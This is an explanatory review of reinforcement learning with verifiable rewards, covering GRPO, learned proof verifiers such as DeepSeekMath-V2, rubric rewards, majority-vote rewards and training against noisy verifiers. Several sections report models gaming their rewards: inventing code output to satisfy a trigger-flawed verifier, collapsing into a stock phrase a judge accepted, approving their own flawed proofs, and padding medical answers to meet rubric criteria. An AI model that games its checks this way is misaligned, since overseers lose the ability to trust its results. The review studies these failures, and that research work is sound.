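Short factual questions fit the law less well. They are easy to mark against an answer key, yet R1-Zero answered only 30.3% of one set correctly and R1 30.1%. DeepSeek's exact rewards covered maths, code and logic, so these scores don't test the law directly. GRPO would still have trouble with such questions, because a model rarely guesses a fact it doesn't know, and reinforcing one fact doesn't teach it others.

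Progress was fastest on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges which of two responses is better, R1-Zero won 24.7% of comparisons and R1 won 87.6%. About 25 points of the increase came in the final training stage, which added a reward model trained on preferences. Part of this gain may come from R1 learning what model judges prefer, because another language model had supplied the preferences.

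DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 steps, after finding that longer training led to reward hacking, whereas R1-Zero had trained against exact rules for 10,400 steps. So performance on a hard-to-check task can improve quickly at first, but an exact check seems to allow improvement to continue for much longer.

Mathematical results from 2026 also vary in how well they fit Wei's law. Some came from formal proof, which the law covers best. For example, the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof of Erdős Problem #728, according to a 2026 write-up by Nat Sothanaphan cited in the current version of *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025). OpenAI's proof that Landau-Siegel zeros don't exist fits less well, because an expert would need a few hours to read even the shortened version, and Wei's second condition specifies a few seconds.

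Easy checks could still have made that proof possible, if practice on problems with known answers taught the model to reason well in general. Models trained to judge written proofs, more training data or more computing power could also explain it. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how OpenAI trained the model, and OpenAI publishes much less about its training than DeepSeek did for R1 or Google DeepMind did for AlphaProof.

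Mathematics has advantages besides being easy to check. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its base model was trained on a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and that this gave reinforcement learning plausible attempts to work on. Companies also invest more in tasks they can measure. So even if progress matched ease of checking perfectly, it would be hard to tell how much of it was due to the checks. A fair test would keep the data, model and spending the same and change only how hard the answers are to judge.

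### Why it helps when the check is simpler to learn

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) comes close to that test. It starts from a puzzle about two ways to train a generator using pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. A developer can train the generator on the pairs directly, or first train a reward model on them and then use its scores to train the generator on new samples. The second method usually works better, even though the reward model was trained only on the same pairs.

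Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions the two methods should give the same result. They then compared the methods on summaries of online posts, using the same data, starting model and training algorithm for both. In the two-stage method, the generator wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. This method's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher across different amounts of data.

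The paper's explanation is that a good verifier can be much simpler than a good generator, so a model can learn it from fewer examples. In Swamy and colleagues' maze example, a model can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but it needs to know which way to turn at every square to produce one. Once a model has learned the simple rule, reinforcement learning needs to consider only the generators that do well by some simple rule, a much smaller set than the set of all possible generators.

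If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging an output is as complicated as producing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing one about as simple as judging it, and the two-stage method gained only about 1 point. Then they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a summary written by a person. A verifier can't compute that score without the person's summary, and a generator that had it could copy it. With this score, the second stage brought no gain.

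Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the second stage barely changed the result, so the benefit didn't come just from training on more posts. A reward model much smaller than the generator picked summaries about as well as one the generator's size, which suggests that judging summaries was easier than writing them.

These results are the best support for linking premise 1 to premise 2, but they cover only learned verifiers and one kind of writing. Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to exact checks by analogy. In RLVR, nobody has to train the verifier, and the answer key provides a new correct verdict on every sample, so there is less to explain. If their account is right, reinforcement learning should also help most on long tasks with many decisions, but they did not test this.

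### New abilities or more frequent ones

RLVR can raise a model's score by teaching it to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or by making it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these effects by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after training.

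The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries in maths, programming and problems with images. On one set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the single-try score from 26.1% to 42.5%, but coverage at 256 tries fell.

An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen. Suppose the base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and the trained model solves A 90% of the time and B never. The average success rate on a single try rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 tries, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

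Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were just guessing. They read the solutions to 25 grade-school problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found valid reasoning for 24. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, so they might well have written those solutions themselves. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised coverage at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR doesn't create new reasoning abilities, but leave open whether longer training would.

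Later papers have disputed both the conclusion and its cause. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems and found that some moved from unsolved to solved within 256 tries. Losses on other problems increasingly hid these gains, and the paper attributes those losses to training too long on problems the model had already mastered. Training only on problems with no successes in eight tries raised coverage above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. The model learns nothing from a group of eight failures alone, so the gain presumably came from later tries that succeeded.

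*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that more frequent success on easy problems can itself produce a new ability. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes all 20 about once in 27,000 tries, so 256 tries would almost certainly all fail. If the model instead gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in about 36% of single tries.

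Researchers have also tried to predict when coverage will fall. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training helps on questions where the model's most common answer is right, and does harm where the right answer appears but isn't the most common. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no such harm if the verifier is accurate. But the equation treats one question in isolation, so the harm may come from small groups of sampled answers that include no correct ones, or from training on other questions.

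*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theorem that could reconcile the two sides. If training has reduced success on problems that the base model rarely solves, the base model must overtake the trained one at some number of tries. Otherwise the trained model can stay ahead, as Liu and colleagues had reported after a long training run called ProRL.

Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities or only sharpens existing ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers models gave, but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the usual compromise that RLVR mainly sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

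A higher single-try score benefits someone who wants one good answer, and it is enough to support premise 2's claim that good answers become cheap. Wei's prediction that AI will solve every checkable task requires training to do more than raise that score, because some of those tasks can't yet be solved by any base model, even in thousands of tries.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found a case where a model still improved in training when random rewards replaced the verifier's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised a Qwen2.5-Math model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, so the information in the real verdicts added only about 8 points in that experiment. Rewarding the format alone, or even wrong answers, also raised scores.

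One explanation for why random rewards can raise a model's score is clipping. Suppose clipping ignores training updates that would change a token's probability by more than 20%. For a token with probability 0.9, clipping stops a fall at 0.72, but the upper limit is 1.08, which a probability can't reach. For a token with probability 0.1, the limits are 0.08 and 0.12, so clipping restricts both directions equally. Random rewards push probabilities up as often as down, so on balance clipping favours what the model already tends to write. This can raise the score if those tendencies are good. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) agrees that, under random rewards, clipping mostly affects how varied the answers are.

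Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the layers of Qwen models and argues that uninformative rewards switched them from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. If so, part of the improvement came from recall rather than better mathematics. The starting score may also have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that one experiment left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box.

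The effect also occurs outside Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to versions of OLMo-2, another open model. Two versions trained on identical answers and rewards changed by different amounts, so the starting model matters. When random tokens replaced the questions, the final accuracy depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an ordinary instruction to solve a maths problem.

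These results make it harder to attribute score gains after RLVR to the verifier, particularly in experiments on Qwen2.5 models. Yue and colleagues also relied mainly on Qwen2.5 models, but the Llama model they tested behaved the same way.

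## Training verifiers for work that has no answer key

RLVR depends on a program that can mark millions of answers. No such program exists for a proof in ordinary English or a reply to a worried patient, so developers train models to judge this kind of work and use their verdicts as the reward. Premise 2 then applies only to the extent that the learned verifier's judgement can be trusted, which depends largely on who or what taught it.

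### Judging the result or the steps

An outcome judge reads a whole answer and returns one verdict or score, as OpenAI's verifier did in 2021. A process reward model scores each step, like the verifier Lightman and colleagues trained. Both usually produce a number directly, while a generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. This takes more computing, but it lets the verifier redo a calculation or try a counterexample, and someone else can check its reasons.

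Process reward models seem well suited to reinforcement learning because they score individual steps, whereas GRPO otherwise gives every token in an answer the same advantage. But they can reward a step that sounds right and is wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a generator trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when its answers were reworded, because much of what it had learned was phrasing.

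To train a generative verifier, developers need many proofs, good and bad, with reliable labels. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three language models give five verdicts between them on each proof, and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked a sample from each of the 30 batches and threw out 12 batches. In the other 18, they agreed with 94.3% of the labels they checked. The process took under 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labelling everything by hand.

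Training on these labels raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on human-labelled proofs from 72.5% to 82.4%. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the three labelling models, scored about 75% on the same proofs. A verifier can therefore become more accurate than the models that labelled its training data, if doubtful labels are filtered out first.

This training rewarded only the final verdict, and a model that guesses between "valid" and "invalid" is right half the time, so sloppy reasoning often earned a reward. Some runs drifted into repeated phrases and abrupt conclusions, then broke down within 5 to 10 training steps. Yang and colleagues added another model that looked only for such symptoms and cancelled the reward when it found them. Kong and colleagues went further and rewarded their verifier for reasons that matched an expert's analysis. It then rejected 72.1% of invalid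 proofs, compared with 67.3% when they rewarded only the verdict.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to mark proofs

The most complete attempt to train a generator this way is DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025. To build it, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began by having a model write proofs for 17,503 contest problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

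The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and predicts the score. Its reward for the prediction is:

score reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

A verifier that predicts 0.5 for a proof the expert scored 1 therefore gets half the reward. But it could predict 0 for a flawed proof, invent a flaw to justify the score, and still get full reward. To prevent this, mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team used the grades to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with invented reasons could get no reward.

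The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed just as accurate. The meta-verifier assigned these quality ratings, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so the improvement is weaker evidence than experts' grades would be. The idea behind meta-verification is still sound, because confirming a reported flaw is usually easier than finding it, as Christiano argued about security holes.

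Shao and colleagues next used the verifier to train the generator. When they first asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded it for judging itself accurately as well:

reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-analysis

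The verifier supplies the proof's score, and the quality of the self-analysis is graded in the same way as the verifier's own analyses. If that quality is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator earns a small reward for admitting that its proof failed and a much larger one for a correct proof, so it does best by finding and repairing flaws before it finishes. But the formula rewards the generator for agreeing with the verifier, which is not quite the same as being honest. If both miss a flaw, the generator still gets the full reward.

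As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them, so the team gradually automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times. The meta-verifier then checked every reported flaw several times, and a flaw was confirmed if most of those checks agreed. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw was confirmed, it received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

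This procedure replaced the experts entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. However, a label of 1 means only that repeated searches found no flaw.

The published results rest on two kinds of grading:

| Test | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Experts |
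| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's DeepThink on the easier half, competitive on the harder half | DeepSeek's experts; other graders had scored the rival models |
| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category | DeepSeek's own verifier |
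| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs | DeepSeek's own verifier |

The comparison on the in-house problems is the least convincing, because DeepSeek had trained its generator to satisfy that kind of verifier and nobody had trained GPT-5 that way. The contest results are much more convincing, because experts confirmed them and because the model had usually identified the real faults in its own proofs when it failed to solve a problem fully.

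Achieving the contest scores also took a lot of checking. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, which is 4,096 checks before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

### What eight checks add to one

Kong and colleagues used the same principle to grade AdvancedMathBench. Their verifier checks each proof eight times, and they accept the proof only if all eight checks accept it. If each check has a 30% chance of catching a certain flaw, the chance that at least one of the eight catches it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The rule also causes more valid proofs to be rejected. If each check wrongly rejects a valid proof 3% of the time, the chance that at least one of the eight rejects it is 1 − 0.97⁸, or 22%.

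Both calculations assume that the passes err independently, and Kong and colleagues' own results show that they don't. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the figures were:

| | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the eight-pass rule | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| With the rule, if errors were independent | 19% | Almost 100% |
| With the rule, as measured | 79.4% | 85.0% |

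The passes mostly gave the same verdict, so the rule accepted most of the valid proofs but failed to catch most of the flaws that a single pass had missed.

A verifier that catches an average of 30% of flaws per pass may catch some flaws often and others never. If it has a 60% chance of catching each of half the flaws and no chance of catching the rest, eight passes will catch only about 50% of all flaws, because more passes by the same verifier won't help with flaws it can't recognise.

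Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, and converted the average into a number of independent votes:

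effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives the equivalent of 9/4.13, or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

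The figure of two votes doesn't apply directly to proofs. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous enough to divide the 100 people, so some of the "errors" were defensible readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when the same panel chose the better of two responses, which is closer to what reward models do.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) suggests how to choose a better panel. In one test of preferences, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was only 0.07. By Kohli's formula, two leading models are worth 1.4 votes and a mixed pair is worth almost 1.9, although the smaller model's vote is less accurate. The pattern was weaker on a second dataset, about safety.

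### Rubrics in medicine and science

In medicine, a response can be right in some respects and wrong in others, so a single verdict loses a lot of information. A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. In one version of the method, each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the share of the total weight that a response earns. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9.

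Suppose someone asks about chest pain. The rubric might require the response to recommend emergency care (essential), ask how long the pain has lasted (important) and use plain language (optional). A response that meets the first and last requirements earns 1.3 of a possible 2.0 points, for a reward of 0.65. Another version of the method, which usually worked slightly better, shows a judge the whole rubric and asks for one rating from 1 to 10.

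Gunjal and colleagues tested these rewards on part of HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors:

| What the judge had during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

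The best model-written rubrics did about as well as the doctors', but only when the model had a good answer to work from. Training with rubrics therefore still required an expert's answer, though it made better use of one. In the study's main comparisons, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded HealthBench, so some of the HealthBench gains may reflect how that model grades. A smaller gain on multiple-choice science questions is harder to explain this way.

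A later study from the same company, Scale AI, examined what happens when training continues against such a judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated two faults that look the same in the score. The judge can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can leave out something that matters.

To measure the judge's errors, they compared its verdicts with those of three stronger models. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three models marked as unmet. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training when GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges made similar mistakes, most often accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion.

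The stronger judge didn't solve the other problem. When the three models compared medical responses using the rubric, they preferred the trained generator's responses on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained generator's on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by about 1 point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

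Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what rubrics can easily list. In their sample, 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for containing something, and 9% for being correct or leaving something out. A long response that mentions everything relevant therefore scores well even if some of it is false. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since they did not train a generator on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the effect disappeared.

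*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in clinical consultations. Two language models judged the answers without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of comparisons, and the other did in nearly all of them. The judges disagreed in science, but both preferred the trained model in dialogue and creative writing, so rubric training can improve open-ended work. The damage seems worst where an extra sentence can be dangerously wrong, though the judges may share a bias toward short answers.

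### Rewards from a model's own majority vote

Some researchers have tried to train models without any outside judgement. They have a model answer each question many times and reward every answer that matches the most common one. This costs little and at first works surprisingly well. Gupta and Joshi report that training a 7-billion-parameter model on the questions of the 2024 AIME contest, without the answers, raised its score on those questions from 12.9% to 40.2%.

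The rewards can be accurate even when the key is usually wrong. In the same study, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. If a model gives ten wrong answers and only two of them agree, the vote picks a wrong key, but the other eight answers still correctly get a reward of zero.

Majority voting can reinforce errors, because rewarding the most common answer makes it more common whether or not it is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that an ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant. If the odds double each round, an answer that starts with a 40% share rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%. When the researchers trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, only 3 changed between right and wrong. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in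 its initial answer.

On a training set of about 17,000 problems, every version of the method eventually collapsed: the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable on training sets of 128 problems or fewer and collapsed on sets of 512 or more.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for how a model can collapse into giving one answer to everything. Training on each problem pushes the model towards the answer it already favours for that problem. But all the problems share the same weights, so they all reinforce any habit that affects every answer, such as a tendency to answer with a certain number. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to settle, while the shared habit grows at the same speed. Above some number of problems,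 the habit takes over first and the model may collapse. In a small network, removing the direction shared across problems prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In Ding's simplified setting, a model that starts out confident enough never collapses, but this guarantee doesn't carry over to real networks, which change more as they train.

Checking a small share of answers against an outside source can prevent training from collapsing if the questions are chosen well. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first showed that training stayed stable when they ignored questions whose majority answer was wrong, so those wrong answers were causing the collapse. They then obtained true answers for 20% of the questions. This prevented collapse when they chose the questions where the true answer would change the advantages most, but not when they chose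 questions at random.

For example, suppose a model gives the same wrong answer four times and the right answer four times, and the tie is broken in favour of the wrong one. Replacing it with the true answer reverses the sign of all eight advantages. If all eight answers are wrong, the true answer only sets the advantages to zero. Nobody can calculate this change before obtaining the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict which majority answers were wrong and which of those were most worth correcting.

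The other remedy is an exact checker. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes the majority answer and tries to prove it in Lean. If the proof succeeds, the matching answers are rewarded. If it fails, the majority answer is penalized and the remaining answers compete for a small reward, so no answer is rewarded for agreement alone. Only one answer per question goes to Lean, which limits the work. Gupta and Joshi report that the method averaged 35.40% across nine benchmarks for one model, compared with 35.56% for training on the true answers. It reached this score even though the system accepted some wrong answers, which happens because translating a problem into Lean sometimes changes it.

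### One model in both roles

In the contest runs of DeepSeekMath-V2, a single set of weights wrote the proofs and graded them. One model can therefore be both generator and verifier. The early generator tended to approve its own flawed proofs, which showed that a model needs training for each job. Once it has that training, checking no longer has to be a separate product. A user who asks for a proof also gets some of the checking, and the model can fix a mistake before anyone sees it.

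The drawback of using the same model to write and check proofs is that the checks are less independent. Training mostly removes the errors that the verifier catches, so even 64 checks by the same model may all miss the errors that remain. Agreement between the two roles is strong evidence against careless slips but much weaker evidence against a shared misunderstanding.

A generator and its verifier can share weights when the check is simple enough. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target such as 24, and judged their own solutions. Around step 200, the models began to exploit leniency in their own judging, and the accuracy of the rewards fell. It then recovered, and the models kept getting better at the puzzle. Checking whether an expression equals the target takes little of the skill needed to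 find one, so a model can judge solutions that it would have struggled to produce. However, the smaller base model succeeded with only one of two prompts.

A proof has no such simple check, so DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier relied on what it had learned from mathematicians in earlier rounds. After two rounds without them, it could have drifted towards accepting whatever the generator wrote. The expert-graded contest results are the best evidence that it hadn't, at least on problems of that kind. Medicine lacks an equally clear test. The three judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study already agree with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another on similar tasks, and beyond that point it is hard to tell a better verifier from one that just judges differently.

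## What happens when a model is trained against a flawed verifier

Every verifier described so far makes mistakes, and training moves the generator towards whatever the verifier accepts. Premise 3 is that the check stays accurate during this training. In experiments, models usually keep improving when the verifier's mistakes are random, but training can fail completely when the generator can learn to cause mistakes.

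### Youden's index

Youden's index, J, measures how well a verifier separates right answers from wrong ones:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J.

The average training signal scales with J. If an accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, the average reward is 1 minus the false-negative rate for right answers and the false-positive rate for wrong ones. J is the difference between these averages. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, so only differences between answers affect the model.

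Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, which makes J 0.5. Right answers then get an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. If half of the answers in a group are right, the mean reward is 0.45, so right answers average 0.25 above it and wrong ones 0.25 below. With a perfect verifier, both distances would be 0.5. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps.

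The loss of signal is greater on hard problems, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If only one answer in ten is right, the same verifier raises the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.43, leaving about a third of the full signal.

In Rad and colleagues' theory, the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above zero, wrong answers gradually disappear. At zero, the model drifts without improving, and below zero, wrong answers take over. To test this, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, and the team flipped some of them at random to produce chosen error rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first try. After training, the results were:

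| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The boundary appears at zero, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that a model trained with any positive J will eventually be as accurate as one trained with a perfect verifier. The experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when all the noisy runs were still behind.

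The theory assumes that the verifier is equally likely to err whatever the answer contains. It also leaves out the penalty that many developers use to keep a model close to its starting point. Gupta and Joshi point out that with this penalty, the final accuracy itself depends on J, so longer training may not make up for the verifier's errors.

### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short programming problems. They reversed all the test results in randomly chosen groups of answers. The final score, roughly the share of unit tests passed, stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% baseline when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about 2 points at 30%. It fell substantially when they reversed 40% or more. Because they used only 90 validation problems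 and a few runs per setting, the true drop at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

Reversing a whole group is a mild error. It changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so if it happens 20% of the time, the average signal still points the right way at 60% of its strength. Flipping individual test results does more damage because it creates differences between equally good answers, and GRPO trains on those differences. At a 10% error rate, the model ended at 88.3% with whole-group errors and 85.2% with individual ones.

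Tolerance for verifier errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a Qwen2.5 model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model of similar size in the same study collapsed when 30% were flipped, an error rate at which J is still 0.4.

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score during training was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% with real tests. These were single runs, and the judges differed in both the number and kinds of mistakes they made. The claim in the paper's title therefore applies best to errors that average out over many attempts, because a generator can learn to exploit a mistake that the judge makes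 every time.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

The language-model judge that accepted a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 has a J of about 0.5, the same as the verifier in the worked example. If only J mattered, the two would be equally good for training.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed why they may not be. The paper defines an error as random if it depends on nothing about the question or answer except whether the answer is right, and as systematic if it depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. Gupta and Joshi add that a systematic false positive is exploitable if the generator can produce the feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

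Egashira and colleagues trained models to add long decimal numbers, a task where a program can always compute the true answer. They then added one flaw at a time to the verifier. One version accepted any response that contained the name of a certain programming language. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an exact verifier. The model had learned to write text that looked like code and make up the code's output.

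That verifier never rejected a right answer, so J could not fall below zero, and the theory of random errors would not predict a collapse. It fails here because wrong answers with the trigger get the same reward as right ones. If two of eight answers are right and three are wrong but contain the trigger, all five get the same positive advantage, so the update reinforces the trigger more often than correct arithmetic. The trigger also works on every question, whereas the correct answer changes from sum to sum.

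A polite opening word did less harm as a trigger, because a model can include it and still solve the problem correctly. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Once nearly every response contained the word, the verifier accepted nearly everything, so all the rewards in a group were equal and the model stopped learning.

Egashira and colleagues predict which of these will happen from a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from an exact verifier. A common trigger leads to collapse if its conditional advantage is negative and to a plateau if it is positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tend to disappear during training.

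The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. One verifier accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true sum, and training stalled. When the verifier accepted these wrong answers on only one side of the sum, it made fewer errors at first, but the final results were worse. The one-sided errors seem to have trained the models to overestimate or underestimate.

False negatives were much less dangerous than false positives, even in an extreme case, because a model still needs a right answer to get around them. One verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so almost no right answers earned a reward at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, the OLMo model learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

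The researchers planted these flaws, but models also find accidental ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became a stock phrase that its judge accepted. In another, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Unit tests that miss bugs also make systematic errors, since they accept the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the damage in an experiment with preregistered main analyses. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks, five times each. One copy's rewards came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from a different set of about 100 per task.

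The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new problems, the copy trained on the larger set was only 0.2 points better, and the analysis ruled out an average gap above 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Two other small models gave similar results.

This is the MBPP study mentioned earlier, in which only about half of the apparent false positives were really wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, so the experiment compared two flawed verifiers.

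The false positives did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. The model apparently never learned a way to fool the tests on many tasks, which probably explains why the errors did so little harm. This might change with a larger model or longer training. Zhang limits the claim to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps, though a follow-up run twice as long showed no increase in false positives either.

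### How far the evidence reaches

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the generator can find and reproduce it. This explains most of the apparent contradictions. In Plesner and colleagues' study, the verifier's errors changed at random, so the model could not learn from them. Zhang's errors were consistent, but each was limited to a single task, while Egashira and colleagues' trigger worked on every task.

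However, the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models above 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and several central results each come from a single run. The survey found no training studies of agents that carry out long tasks, for which checks are often weakest.

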